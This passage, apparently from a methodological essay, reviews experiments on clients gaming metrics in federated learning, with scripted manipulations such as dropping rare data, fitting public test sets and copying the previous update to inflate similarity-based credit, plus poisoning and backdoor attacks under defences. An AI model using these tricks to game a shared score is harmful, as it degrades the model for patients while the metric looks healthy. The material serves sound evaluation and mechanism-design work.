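INFLATE OWN CONTRIBUTION    (otherwise as HONEST)
    alter   model + (model - previous_model)
```

The Fashion-MNIST experiment scripts a client to drop unrewarded data. In the version above, the client still claims the full dataset size. An investigator should also test a client that reports its reduced size, and could vary how much data the client drops. A hospital that removes every rare scan is easier to catch in an audit than one that removes half, and removing half may earn most of the benefit.

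A client can fit the public set only if the coordinator has published the test images with their labels. If the coordinator publishes only the score, a client can still make small changes to its update and keep those followed by a higher score. This is slower, and because other clients' updates also change the score, the client would need many rounds to tell a good change from luck. The investigator can vary $k$, the number of copies, to see what share of the training has to be on the public set before welfare falls. If the federation has plenty of data and $k$ is small, the extra images may help a little, in which case the behaviour isn't gaming.

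Selective participation changes the shared model by leaving out the absent client's updates. Suppose hospital B, whose rare cases slightly lower the score on common diagnoses, contributes for 30 rounds and skips the last ten, when the coordinator takes the final score. The shared model drifts towards common diagnoses, so the score rises and accuracy on rare ones falls. Clients also miss rounds for ordinary reasons, such as a broken server, so the honest baseline should include the same number of absences, spread at random, to isolate the effect of their timing. The Fashion-MNIST federation can't test this behaviour as it stands, because every client takes part in every round.

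To inflate its own contribution, a client has to exploit the rule that divides the credit. Some rules avoid the cost of repeatedly re-averaging the model by comparing directions: the closer a client's update points to the average update, the more credit it gets. Take a model with only two parameters, and suppose that the other hospitals' average update moves the first by 3 and the second by 1. Hospital B's unusual cases lead it to move them by 1 and 3. The cosine of the angle between the two updates, which is 1 when they point the same way, is

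$$\frac{3 \times 1 + 1 \times 3}{\sqrt{10}\,\sqrt{10}} = 0.6$$

If the model has been moving in much the same direction from round to round, B can score higher by sending back the previous round's movement, which the last script computes from the two most recent models. B then scores close to 1 without training, and the federation loses the information in B's rare cases.

The earlier version of Kim and colleagues' paper lists "similarity adjustment" of this sort among a client's possible manipulations, along with reshuffling labels and making up uninformative data. But the script has to match the scoring rule. Under leave-one-out scoring, a client would probably do better by dropping data and fitting the public set.

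### What the reference class leaves out

Kim and colleagues allow a gaming client any available action, including, in principle, every way of choosing data and perturbing an update. Their experiments use one fixed script at a time, so they give only a lower bound on the manipulability index.

Suppose an investigator tests what happens when hospital A keeps all, half or none of its rare scans. The public score is 90.0%, 90.6% and 91.0% respectively, so the largest measured gain is one point. If keeping a fifth of them would have given 91.3%, the test has underestimated the true worst case, which is at least 1.3 points.

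Strictly, the result is a lower bound only if there is no random variation between runs. With variation, the largest of several measured gains is probably inflated by chance. For example, if ten scripts have no effect on the score and chance alone moves each measurement by half a point in a typical run, the largest of the ten measured gains will be about 0.8 points on average. Researchers can correct for this by picking the script with the largest gain in one set of runs, running it again with new random seeds, and reporting only the second result.

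A reference class can be too wide. In the earlier averaging example, the smallest hospital had a weight of 0.1, and the other two together contributed 1.98 to the average. If the smallest hospital can send any number, it can set the average to 2.50 by returning 5.20. With no limit on updates, a single client controls the model, and every set of rules looks equally bad. A server that rejects extreme updates would prevent this, so the reference class should include the limit that the real server enforces. It should also exclude behaviours that need information the client doesn't have, such as the other hospitals' updates for the current round.

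I would therefore expect the class to come out of a conversation with the people who run the federation.

 They know which data a client could leave out unnoticed and which figures the server takes on trust.

### Writing the cooperative clients

Joint behaviour needs a list of members and something that they do together. The published version of Kim and colleagues' paper defines a cooperative scenario but reports no value for the Price of Cooperation, and the coalition experiments in the earlier version chart only whether welfare rises or falls. An investigator has to write these scripts more or less from scratch. Three plausible ones are:

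```
POOL DATA                   (otherwise as HONEST)
    choose  the combined data of all members
    claim   number of examples in the client's own data

SHARE CALIBRATION           (otherwise as HONEST)
    choose  all of data, with labels corrected to the members' common guide

ABSTAIN TOGETHER            (otherwise as HONEST)
    join    as HONEST, but never in a round the members agreed to skip
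```

The claimed size in the first script is easy to get wrong. Suppose ten hospitals hold 3,000 scans each and three of them pool their data. If each of the three claims the combined 9,000, together they account for 27,000 of the 48,000 claimed scans, which raises their share of the weight from 30% to 56%. The run would then measure the effect of the three hospitals dominating the average along with the benefit of pooling.

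Shared calibration should help if the guide is right. If the guide is wrong, all the members make the same mistake, and averaging no longer cancels it out. The investigator can test both by giving the members a guide with a known error. Abstention can also help or harm. Hospitals with a faulty make of scanner might agree to sit out until the manufacturer repairs it, or hospitals with many rare cases might agree to skip the final rounds to raise the public score.

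A coalition's size can decide whether it does harm. In the earlier version of their paper, Kim and colleagues model a coalition with dials like those in the single-client example. In a simple case with $m$ identical members, the change in welfare is

$$\Delta W = m\,r_1 - \phi\left(\frac{m\,r_2}{1+\alpha}\right)^2$$

Here $r_1$ is each member's reward for useful work, $r_2$ its reward for manipulation, $\phi$ the harm that joint manipulation does to others, and $\alpha$ the strength of the penalty on manipulation. With $r_1 = 2$, $r_2 = 1$, $\phi = 0.25$ and no penalty, a coalition of four raises welfare by 4, a coalition of eight leaves it unchanged, and a coalition of ten lowers it by 5, because the benefit grows in proportion to the number of members while the harm grows with the square of that number. With a penalty of $\alpha = 1$, the coalition of ten instead raises welfare by 13.75.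 Testing only one coalition size could easily give the wrong impression of the rules.

Kim and colleagues state that such a coalition can form whenever its joint gain exceeds the cost of organising it, but the members could also act alone. With the same rewards and no penalty, two clients gain 2.5 each separately and 10 together. If organising costs 7, the coalition has a surplus of 3, which is less than the 5 its members would gain in total by acting alone. Donahue and Kleinberg's model handles this better, because its players compare the groups they could join. Phillips and colleagues' notion of a stable equilibrium offers a similar check on how much data each member contributes. An investigator can script any coalition, but should look first at those whose members would want to stay.

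Repetition can hold a coalition together. Bi, Gupta and Yang, in *Understanding Federated Learning*, analyse two participants who play tit-for-tat, each copying what the other did in the previous round. A participant gets $R$ per round if both cooperate, $T$ if it alone defects, and $S$ if it alone cooperates. It values each round at a fraction $\gamma$ of the one before. If it defects once, it gets $T$ now and $S$ in the next round, when the other retaliates, after which both cooperate again. Cooperating throughout would have brought $R$ in both rounds. So defection doesn't pay if $R + \gamma R > T + \gamma S$, which gives

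$$\gamma > \frac{T - R}{R - S}$$

With payoffs of 4 for $R$, 5 for $T$ and 1 for $S$, a participant cooperates if $\gamma$ exceeds one third. If $T$ rises to 6, the threshold is two thirds.

Tit-for-tat doesn't specify what signal a client reacts to or when the run ends, so the investigator has to decide both when building it into a testbed. A hospital can't tell from the shared model whether its partner left out its rare scans, so the script needs some other signal with a realistic error rate, such as an audit report. The participants also shouldn't know in advance which round is the last, so the investigator can draw the length of the run at random. If they knew that the run had exactly 40 rounds, a self-interested client would defect in round 40 because nobody could retaliate afterwards, and it would then have no reason to cooperate in round 39 either.

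### Scripted, learned and language-model participants

So far the investigator has scripted every client's behaviour. Scripts are easy to write and inspect, and they allow the all-honest and gaming runs to differ in exactly one respect. But they can only test tricks the investigator thought of. Kim and colleagues list clients that learn their own strategies as future work.

A learning client might control three numbers: the share of unrewarded data it keeps, the number of copies of the public set it adds, and the share of rounds it joins. After each complete run, it receives its reward and adjusts them. It could find the 91.3% that the three scripts above missed, but it may need many runs. If each run takes ten minutes, 500 attempts take about three and a half days, for one client under one set of rules. If several clients learn at once, each faces opponents that keep changing, and their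 strategies may never settle. Yoon and colleagues' framework, in which every client optimises its own objective, addresses this kind of problem. A learning client may also exploit a flaw in the testbed that the real federation doesn't share, so someone has to check what it found before reporting the number.

A third option is to let a language model make the client's decisions. It would receive the federation's rules in plain language and a description of the hospital and its results so far, then choose from a list of actions. This could be useful for rules that are hard to write as equations, such as a vaguely worded contract, and for coalitions whose members have to negotiate. But the model's choices may change with the wording of the instructions, and they are mainly evidence about the model, since a hospital's board might decide quite differently.

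A public-goods game is an easy way to check such a participant before anyone connects it to real training. In a typical version, four players have 10 tokens each and decide how many to put into a common pot. The organiser multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally. Each token contributed returns only 0.4 to the player who gave it, so a player ends up with more by keeping their tokens, whatever the others do. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends up with 16. If one player contributes nothing and the others contribute everything, that player ends up with 22 and the others with 12. A hospital that could supply rare scans is in a similar position, since preparing them takes staff time and the improved model benefits everyone.

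The investigator can then change the game so that a self-interested player has a clear right answer. With a multiplier of 5, each token returns 1.25 to its contributor, so holding back no longer makes sense. A fine larger than the gain from free-riding should have the same effect. If a participant meant to represent a self-interested hospital keeps free-riding in these cases, it isn't responding to the incentives, and its behaviour in the testbed would reveal little about the rules. Passing the check is weaker evidence than failing it, because the game is so well known that a language model may have learned the expected answers from its training data. The test is therefore worth repeating with the same payoffs in an unfamiliar setting.

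## Running the scenarios and computing the effects

Once the clients' programs exist, the investigator can run the scenarios and compare the results. Kim and colleagues outline this in four parts. They set up the honest and gaming behaviours, measure the effect of each single-client deviation, compare an all-honest federation with a mixed one, and compare welfare before and after a coalition forms. Their outline doesn't cover how often to repeat the runs or how to express the uncertainty. With both included, the order of work is:

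1. Fix the rules and the data: how the clients' data is divided, how the server averages updates, what the public metric and welfare measure, and how rewards and audits work.
2. Choose a random seed and run the all-honest scenario.
3. Run the scenario again with the same seed, changing only the programs of the gaming clients.
4. Let both runs settle, then average the metric and welfare over the same final rounds of each.
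5. Subtract the honest figures from the gaming figures.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 with new seeds.
7. Report the average differences with intervals, and state the gaming share and the baseline.

Step 3 is harder than it looks because a hospital that drops half its scans also trains for half as many steps per round, if it makes the same number of passes through its data. Welfare might fall because the model trained on fewer rare cases, or just because it trained for fewer steps. To separate the two, a control scenario can have the same hospitals discard a random half of their scans, common and rare alike. If welfare falls just as far in the control, the choice of scans didn't cause the drop.

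The single-client part of the outline also takes a lot of computing time. With 30 clients and three gaming scripts, each seed needs 90 gaming runs and one honest run. Ten seeds make 910 runs, which take more than six days at ten minutes each. Testing one client from each group of similar clients would shorten this considerably. Kim and colleagues' published results include several Prices of Gaming but no value for the manipulability index, which requires these single-client runs.

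### Letting the runs settle

In the Fashion-MNIST experiment, Kim and colleagues average the results over the last ten of 40 rounds. In their simulator, they discard the initial rounds and average the rest. Averaging smooths out small jumps in accuracy between rounds, but the rounds are not independent measurements, because each starts from the model the previous one produced. Each pair of runs therefore gives a single difference in welfare, however many rounds are averaged.

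Comparing two successive windows of rounds is a simple way to check whether the runs have settled. Suppose accuracy on rare diagnoses rises from 0.890 in rounds 21–30 to 0.898 in rounds 31–40 in the honest run, and from 0.840 to 0.862 in the gaming run. The loss from gaming has shrunk from 0.050 to 0.036 and may well keep shrinking. Gaming might only be slowing the training, in which case a few more rounds would repair most of the damage. But if the real federation stops at round 40 regardless, the loss at round 40 is the one that affects patients.

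Averages can also mislead when a federation has a tipping point. If participation ends near 95% in five runs and near 5% in the other five, no run ends near the average of 50%. It is better to report how many runs collapsed and to average the two groups separately.

### Pairing the runs

A seed is the number a program uses to generate its random choices. In a sandbox, these include the model's starting parameters, the division of the data, the order of the training examples and the selection of gaming clients. Two honest runs with different seeds will reach somewhat different accuracies. If an honest run and a gaming run share a seed, they share some of this random variation, and subtracting one result from the other removes the shared part. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) highly recommends this pairing because it makes smaller differences detectable without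 more runs.

The size of the benefit depends on how closely the paired results move together. If $s_h$ and $s_g$ are the standard deviations of welfare across honest and gaming runs, and $r$ is the correlation between paired runs, the standard deviation $s$ of the difference satisfies

$$s^2 = s_h^2 + s_g^2 - 2\,r\,s_h\,s_g$$

With unrelated seeds $r$ is zero, and the last term disappears. The following hypothetical results have the same averages as Kim and colleagues' experiment:

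| Seed | Honest welfare | Gaming welfare | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.905 | 0.880 | 0.025 |
| 2 | 0.871 | 0.822 | 0.049 |
| 3 | 0.921 | 0.868 | 0.053 |
| 4 | 0.889 | 0.873 | 0.016 |
| 5 | 0.904 | 0.867 | 0.037 |
| Average | 0.898 | 0.862 | 0.036 |

Seed 2 produced low welfare in both runs, so comparing its gaming run with its honest run exaggerates the harm less than looking at the gaming figure alone. The losses have a standard deviation of 0.0157, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.017 to 0.055 for the average loss. Treating the two columns as unrelated samples would give a wider interval of 0.005 to 0.067. The paired interval puts the Price of Gaming between about 2% and 6% of honest welfare.

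Reusing a seed doesn't guarantee that the runs stay paired. Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, describe the problem in agent-based models, which simulate a population person by person. Most programs take random numbers from a single sequence, so a change that uses more or fewer of them shifts every later draw. In a federation, if hospital A drops 1,000 of its 2,000 scans, shuffling the rest takes fewer draws. Hospital B then starts at a different point in the sequence and trains on its own scans in a different order, even though B's behaviour hasn't changed. Buffalo and colleagues propose computing each random number from a label for the event that needs it, such as "seed 3, hospital B, round 12, shuffle". With this method, dropping A's scans leaves B's order unchanged.

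*Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues, 2024) found that aligning the random numbers in this way reduced the number of simulations that models of health and disease needed for a given precision, by more than a factor of ten in some applications. The saving in federated training is probably smaller, because after the first round hospital B receives a different shared model in the gaming run, so its training diverges even if it sees the same scans in the same order. The hardware also adds some variation. A seed fixes the random numbers but not necessarily the program's result, and exact repeatability is often impractical on the graphics processors that train neural networks (*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, 2026).

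New seeds should also change which participants game the metric. If the same nine hospitals game it in every run, even fifty seeds give a precise estimate only for those nine, and a different nine with more of the rare cases might do twice the damage. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) deals with a similar problem in comparing language models that play games against a shared set of opponents. Its formula for the smallest detectable difference counts variation between opponents separately from variation between seeds.

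### How many seeds

To choose the number of seeds, *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* suggests running a pilot of about ten, computing the standard deviation $s$ of the paired difference, and deciding on the smallest difference $\Delta$ that would matter. The usual approximation for the number of pairs is then

$$n \approx \left(\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)\,s}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

The 1.96 allows a 5% risk of finding an effect where there is none, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of size $\Delta$. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* uses the same two defaults. The approximation is too optimistic for small $n$, because a few runs give only a rough idea of the spread. For a welfare loss of 0.036, the requirements are:

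| Standard deviation of the paired difference | Pairs by the formula | Pairs after the small-sample correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.02 | 3 | 5 |
| 0.04 | 10 | 12 |
| 0.06 | 22 | 24 |

Given the spread in the five-seed example, four pairs (eight runs) would be enough. Without pairing, the investigator would need seven honest and seven gaming runs, or fourteen in all.

These figures are for an effect as large as the one Kim and colleagues found. A coordinator who wants to rule out a loss of 0.01 would need about 22 pairs. Detecting the effect of a single client's deviation takes many more. If nine gaming clients together lower welfare by 0.036 and each contributes equally, one client lowers it by 0.004, and detecting that takes about 120 pairs for each client and script. Needing so many pairs may be the main practical obstacle to estimating the manipulability index in a sandbox.

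Too few seeds can hide a real effect. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) compares two learning algorithms whose average scores over ten seeds were 3,690 and 5,323. The difference was statistically significant with ten seeds but not with five. However, investigators who keep adding seeds until a result is significant will eventually reach significance by chance, so they should fix the number of seeds in advance.

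Testing many scripts makes it harder to get a significant result from a few seeds. *Silent Reward and Environment Defects in EV Charging Simulation Benchmarks* (2026) reports a study that used seven seeds because of its computing budget, and doesn't claim that seven is adequate. The study treats each seed as one pair and corrects for making 24 comparisons. The test uses all $2^7 = 128$ ways of assigning a plus or minus sign to the seven differences, so even if all seven point the same way, the two-sided p-value is 2/128, or 0.016. With 24 comparisons, the correction requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/24, or 0.0021, so no result could have passed. An investigator who tested eight gaming scripts on three measures would also make 24 comparisons, and would need at least ten seeds for any result to pass.

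### The Fashion-MNIST result

In Kim and colleagues' image experiment, nine of the 30 clients neglected the tail classes. The averages over the last ten rounds were:

| Measure | All honest | 30% gaming | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head accuracy on public images (the metric) | 0.868 | 0.972 | +0.104 |
| Tail accuracy on test images (welfare) | 0.898 | 0.862 | −0.036 |
| Overall accuracy on test images | 0.877 | 0.888 | +0.011 |

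The Price of Gaming is 0.036/0.898, or 4.0%. A coordinator who saw only the head metric and overall accuracy would think the model had improved. The loss is also more serious than 4% suggests, because the model went from 102 mistakes per 1,000 tail images to 138, an increase of about a third.

The table comes from one honest run and one gaming run, with no intervals. The main worry is the variation between training runs, not the number of test images. If the tail test set has 5,000 images, as the standard dataset allows, the uncertainty from the choice of images is about 0.0065, less than a fifth of the loss.

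Kim and colleagues' later experiments give a rough idea of how much results vary between runs. In one, they varied how much the tail classes counted in the public score. Honest clients ignore the score, so this shouldn't affect the all-honest runs, yet honest welfare came out at 0.892, 0.886 and 0.880. The standard deviation of these values is about 0.006. If gaming runs vary as much and pairing doesn't reduce the variation, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 0.008. The loss of 0.036 is more than four times that, so the drop in tail accuracy is probably real. But this estimate rests on only three values, and the true spread could easily be several times larger.

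Kim and colleagues also repeated the experiment with 20% and 40% of clients gaming, and report that the price of gaming rose with the share of clients doing it. They report that welfare was higher in the honest federation under every other seed and training setting they tried. They give no figures for these checks, but anyone could produce the missing intervals with a few hours of computing, using the published notebook that reruns all their experiments.

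Two of the later experiments include a scenario close to the original one, with 30% of clients gaming and a score that covers only the head classes. They aren't exact repeats, because the data was divided differently among the clients. The Prices of Gaming are 6.1% and 5.8%, somewhat above the original 4.0%, but the metric rose by only 0.039 and 0.047, less than half of the original 0.104. One explanation is that the gaming clients trained on the public images in the original experiment but not in the later ones. The welfare loss seems more stable than the metric gain, whose size depends heavily on which data the gaming clients can access.

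How much weight the tail classes deserve is a separate question. Head accuracy on unseen images, calculated earlier on the assumption of a single balanced test set, rose by 0.058. Let $v$ be the share of welfare that depends on the tail classes, with the rest on the head classes. Gaming then changes welfare by

$$-0.036\,v + 0.058\,(1 - v)$$

which is negative only if $v$ is greater than 0.058/0.094, or about 62%. Rounding in the published figures could move this threshold by about a percentage point. Kim and colleagues set $v$ at 100%, on the grounds that tail performance may stand for safety-critical cases or minorities. At 50%, which corresponds to overall accuracy, the same behaviour raises welfare by 0.011.

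The threshold is high if the tail is rare. If the hospitals' model changed by the same amounts and 5% of patients had rare diseases, gaming would count as harm only if a correct answer for a patient with a rare disease were worth about 31 times as much as one for a patient with a common disease. A designer might well accept that ratio if the rare diseases are deadly and the common ones clear up by themselves, but the experiment can't determine whether it is right.

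### The simulator's result

Kim and colleagues' simulator gives a far larger effect with the same gaming share:

| Measure | All honest | 30% gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare | 0.952 | 0.325 |
| Public metric | 0.952 | 0.358 |
| Participation | 0.952 | 0.638 |

The Price of Gaming is 0.658, a loss of about two thirds of welfare. The metric fell by 62%, almost as far as welfare, and a third of the participants left, so the figures don't support Kim and colleagues' claim that these visible indicators still look healthy. A coordinator with any record of the honest period would notice both changes immediately. One who had seen only the gamed federation might not, but would find it hard to mistake a metric of 0.358 on a scale from 0 to 1 for success.

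The gap between metric and welfare grew from zero to 0.033, which is small compared with the welfare loss of 0.627. Between the honest and the mixed federation, the metric fell along with welfare, so this comparison doesn't show the pattern of a rising score and falling welfare that appears in the Fashion-MNIST experiment.

Much of the simulated loss comes from clients leaving. Welfare equals the participation rate when everyone is honest, so an honest federation that had shrunk to a participation rate of 0.638 would presumably also have had a welfare of 0.638. On that assumption, clients leaving accounts for half of the loss (from 0.952 to 0.638), and the behaviour of those who stayed accounts for the other half (from 0.638 to 0.325). The split depends on which effect is counted first. If behaviour is counted first, it accounts for about three quarters of the loss. In the Fashion-MNIST federation,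 nobody can leave, so the whole 4% loss comes from behaviour.

### Privacy noise and the choice of baseline

Kim and colleagues also tested how privacy noise interacts with gaming on Fashion-MNIST. Each client shrank its update to a length of at most 1, then added random noise with a standard deviation of 0, 0.05 or 0.10 to every number in it. At each noise level, they ran an all-honest federation and one with 30% gaming.

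They computed every price against a single reference, which they describe as the honest run without noise. The table gives their reported prices, followed by prices recomputed against that run and against a matched baseline, the honest run at the same noise level:

| Noise | Honest welfare | Gaming welfare | Reported price | Price against honest run without noise | Price against honest run at same noise |
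|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8831 | 0.8289 | 5.45% | 6.1% | 6.1% |
| 0.05 | 0.8802 | 0.8290 | 5.44% | 6.1% | 5.8% |
| 0.10 | 0.8440 | 0.7807 | 10.95% | 11.6% | 7.5% |

The reported welfare loss doubles at the highest noise level, mostly because noise lowers welfare even without gaming. Noise alone lowers honest welfare from 0.8831 to 0.8440, a loss of 0.0391, and gaming then lowers welfare by another 0.0633. The loss from gaming rises from 6.1% to 7.5% when measured against the matched baseline, which is honest welfare at the same noise level.

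A consortium that is legally required to add noise should use the matched baseline, which measures the additional harm from gaming. If a consortium is still deciding whether to add noise, it may want the fixed baseline, which measures the combined harm from noise and gaming. "Price of Gaming" is a misleading name for that combined measure.

The matched baseline gives only thin evidence for Kim and colleagues' conclusion that even moderate noise can worsen the harm from gaming. The welfare loss from gaming grows from 0.0542 without noise to 0.0633 at the highest noise level, a difference of 0.009. If single runs vary by about 0.006, as the honest runs above suggest, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 0.012 between two such losses. The loss also dips slightly at the middle noise level.

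The choice of baseline can change whether gaming appears to raise or lower the metric. At the highest noise level, gaming raised the head metric from 0.8018 to 0.8592. But the metric was 0.8656 in the honest run without noise, so an investigator who used that run as the baseline for every comparison would conclude that gaming clients had lowered the score they were trying to raise.

The reported prices also don't match the stated reference. With honest welfare of 0.8831, the first price should be 0.0542/0.8831, or 6.1%, rather than 5.45%. All three reported prices fit a reference of about 0.8767, which isn't the honest welfare at any of the three noise levels. The reference most likely came from a different honest run. The discrepancy is less than a percentage point and doesn't change the pattern, but printing the reference value next to each price would have made it easy to spot.

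### Negative prices in the FEMNIST experiment

The baseline matters most in the FEMNIST experiment, where the metric covers digits and welfare covers letters. Of the two defences, FedCC filters out updates by comparing the representations that the clients' models have learned, and Attack-Adaptive Aggregation changes the weight of each update according to how suspicious it looks. Kim and colleagues computed each price against the run without an attack under the same defence:

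| Defence | Attack | Metric | Welfare | Reported price | Price against FedCC without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedCC | None | 0.753 | 0.509 | – | – |
| FedCC | Poisoning | 0.661 | 0.325 | 36.2% | 36.2% |
| FedCC | Backdoor | 0.690 | 0.431 | 15.3% | 15.3% |
| Attack-Adaptive | None | 0.639 | 0.382 | – | 25.0% |
| Attack-Adaptive | Poisoning | 0.789 | 0.502 | −31.5% | 1.3% |
| Attack-Adaptive | Backdoor | 0.696 | 0.420 | −9.9% | 17.6% |

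The same poisoning attack has a price of 0.36 under one defence and −0.32 under the other. In all four attacked runs, the metric and welfare move in the same direction, falling under FedCC and rising under Attack-Adaptive Aggregation. Since none of these runs shows gaming, "Price of Attack" would be a better name for the numbers.

A wide gap between metric and welfare isn't a sign of harm by itself. Kim and colleagues stress that the gap stays positive and sizeable under attack, but it is already 0.244 and 0.258 in the two runs without an attack, perhaps because there are more letters than digits to tell apart. When poisoning raised welfare under Attack-Adaptive Aggregation, the gap also widened, from 0.258 to 0.287.

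They suspect that negative prices come from a poor baseline, for which they give three possible reasons: the defence suppresses useful updates from honest clients, audits target the wrong clients, or the rules affect who takes part. Only the first seems relevant here, since the server picks clients at random and the description of the experiment mentions no audits.

The negative prices may also be due to a poor baseline run. Without an attack, welfare under Attack-Adaptive Aggregation was 0.382, a quarter below the figure under FedCC. Measured against the FedCC baseline, both negative prices become positive, at 1.3% and 17.6%. The poor run may have been due to chance, since only 12 of the 32 clients take part in each round, a source of randomness that the Fashion-MNIST federation doesn't have. The model may also have been learning too slowly to finish in 100 rounds, in which case an attack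 that enlarges some updates could have sped it up.

Switching to the FedCC baseline only partly solves the problem, because it counts any harm the other defence does to honest training as the attacker's. Kim and colleagues recommend looking for patterns rather than single signs, such as whether the measured harm rises steadily as more clients misbehave. Their FEMNIST experiment uses only one share of misbehaving clients, so it can't show such a trend.

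To test which explanation is right, the investigator could repeat the run without an attack under Attack-Adaptive Aggregation, using new seeds and more rounds, and add another run without an attack that uses plain averaging and no defence. If welfare in the repeated run rises to about 0.51, the negative prices came from a bad baseline run. If it stays near 0.38 while plain averaging does much better, the defence is damaging the model even when nobody attacks it, and the coordinator should fix that first.

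## Comparing rules when participants can change their behaviour

A coordinator can test whether changing a rule reduces the harm from gaming by running the same scenario again under the new rule and checking whether the Price of Gaming falls. Kim and colleagues do this for the size of the penalties, the share of the score that comes from public tests, and the weight of the tail classes in the score. In each comparison, 30% of clients game the metric whatever the rule. In a real federation, some of them would presumably stop if the penalty rose far enough, and others might start if it fell.

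### Harsher sanctions

In the simulator, a sanction strength, $\alpha$, sets how harsh the penalties are. Kim and colleagues raised it from 0.3 to 1.5 and kept the other rules the same:

| Sanction strength | Welfare | Participation | Welfare ÷ participation | Price of Gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.316 | 0.637 | 0.496 | 0.668 |
| 0.5 | 0.319 | 0.636 | 0.502 | 0.665 |
| 0.7 | 0.325 | 0.638 | 0.509 | 0.658 |
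| 1.0 | 0.332 | 0.636 | 0.522 | 0.651 |
| 1.5 | 0.340 | 0.632 | 0.538 | 0.643 |

A fivefold increase in sanctions lowered the price by only 2.5 percentage points. The simulator leaves out the main way sanctions could work, because its gaming clients can leave but can't become honest, so this result is weak evidence that sanctions barely work. Welfare did rise relative to participation, so the mix of participants probably improved a little, with honest clients replacing some gaming ones.

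Kim and colleagues take the result to mean that sanctions in this range are nearly high enough to deter gaming but still too low to discourage useful cooperation. The sweep can't locate either threshold because its clients don't decide whether to game and never join coalitions. The participation rate also counts honest and gaming clients together, so a flat rate is little evidence of which clients the sanctions drive away.

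All five prices use the same honest run, with a welfare of 0.952. If audits sometimes flag honest hospitals by mistake, and harsher sanctions make a few of them leave, an all-honest run at $\alpha = 1.5$ would show the resulting loss separately from the harm that gaming does. Repeating the honest scenario under every rule is therefore worth the extra computing time.

### Less weight on public tests

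The second sweep changes the weight $\rho$ on the public part of the score. The rest comes from private tests, whose contents the clients don't see:

| Public weight | Metric | Welfare | Gap | Participation | Price of Gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.399 | 0.341 | 0.058 | 0.673 | 0.642 |
| 0.8 | 0.376 | 0.331 | 0.045 | 0.652 | 0.652 |
| 0.6 | 0.358 | 0.325 | 0.033 | 0.638 | 0.658 |
| 0.4 | 0.339 | 0.317 | 0.021 | 0.621 | 0.667 |
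| 0.2 | 0.320 | 0.309 | 0.011 | 0.603 | 0.675 |

Putting less weight on public tests makes the metric a more accurate measure of welfare, but it also lowers welfare. The gain in accuracy is expected, given how the simulator seems to compute the metric. Welfare falls because clients leave, and since it stays in proportion to participation, honest and gaming clients seem to leave at similar rates.

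Kim and colleagues suggest that a lower public weight reduces everyone's payoff from genuine work. One simple mechanism is pay. If the coordinator pays in proportion to the score, the drop from 0.399 to 0.320 cuts the average payment by about 20%. Raising the rate per point by 25% would restore it and might keep the clients from leaving. The sweep changes what the federation rewards and probably also how much it pays, so it can't show that private tests are bad for welfare. A cleaner comparison would adjust the rate so that an honest client expects the same payment under both rules.

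Kim and colleagues also offer a proof that moving weight from public to private tests can't raise the manipulability index. They assume that clients can affect the private score only by changing welfare. Given that assumption, this part of their argument is sound. For example, a client that raises its public score by 0.10 without changing welfare raises the combined metric by 0.10 at $\rho = 1$ but by only 0.02 at $\rho = 0.2$.

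However, the index also counts honest improvements, which the proof does not account for. Suppose the only available deviation raises welfare by 0.02, the public score by 0.01 and the private score by 0.05, because the private tests contain harder cases. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the index is 0.01/0.03, or 0.33, if all the weight is on public tests. At $\rho = 0.2$, the metric gain is 0.042 and the index quadruples to 1.4, even though nobody in the federation can game the metric.

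The assumption about private tests is also hard to satisfy for long. A client that sees its private score after every round can keep the changes that raise it, much as it could with a public score. The coordinator could report scores only in broad bands, such as to the nearest 0.05, which would hide a rise from 0.871 to 0.874. Kim and colleagues list banding and delayed disclosure among the options, but neither sweep tests them.

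### Adding the tail classes to the score

A private test deters gaming better if it measures what gaming damages. In the original image experiment, gaming raised the head metric by 0.104 and lowered tail accuracy by 0.036. If a private tail test had made up the rest of the score, the combined score would have changed by

$$0.104\,\rho - 0.036\,(1 - \rho)$$

which is positive only if $\rho$ is above 0.036/0.140, or about 26%.

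The third sweep tries something similar with real training. Kim and colleagues gave tail accuracy a weight $\lambda$ in the score that the server sees, and ran the Fashion-MNIST federation with and without gaming clients:

| Tail weight | Honest metric | Gaming metric | Change in metric | Welfare loss | Price of Gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8633 | 0.9101 | +0.0468 | 0.0521 | 5.8% |
| 0.3 | 0.8730 | 0.8913 | +0.0183 | 0.0393 | 4.4% |
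| 0.6 | 0.8755 | 0.8740 | −0.0015 | 0.0289 | 3.3% |

At a tail weight of 0.6, gaming no longer raises the metric. The metric falls slightly, but the change is well within the variation between runs, so the break-even weight could be somewhat above or below 0.6. The pattern is still convincing because giving the tail more weight almost guarantees that more of the damage shows up in the score.

The 0.0232 fall in the welfare loss is much less certain. About half of it, 0.0117, comes from the drop in honest welfare across the sweep, which is probably the variation between runs discussed earlier. The rest comes from welfare in the gaming runs, which rose from 0.8396 to 0.8511. This rise may be real if the gaming clients drop fewer tail images when the tail counts for more, but Kim and colleagues don't describe such an adjustment. If the clients follow the same script at every weight, the rise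 is also due to chance.

Kim and colleagues treat the remaining loss of 3.3% as evidence that a partly aligned score still leaves some risk. But at this weight, a client that cares only about the score gains nothing by dropping the tail. The scripted clients drop it anyway, and would do so even if the coordinator fined them. Real clients might stop, which would eliminate the loss, or they might continue because preparing rare scans takes staff time. To find out which, the investigator has to model how clients choose.

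### Solving for the gaming share

Suppose a client's advantage from gaming, net of its costs, depends on the share $s$ of clients that already game:

$$0.10 - 0.25\,s$$

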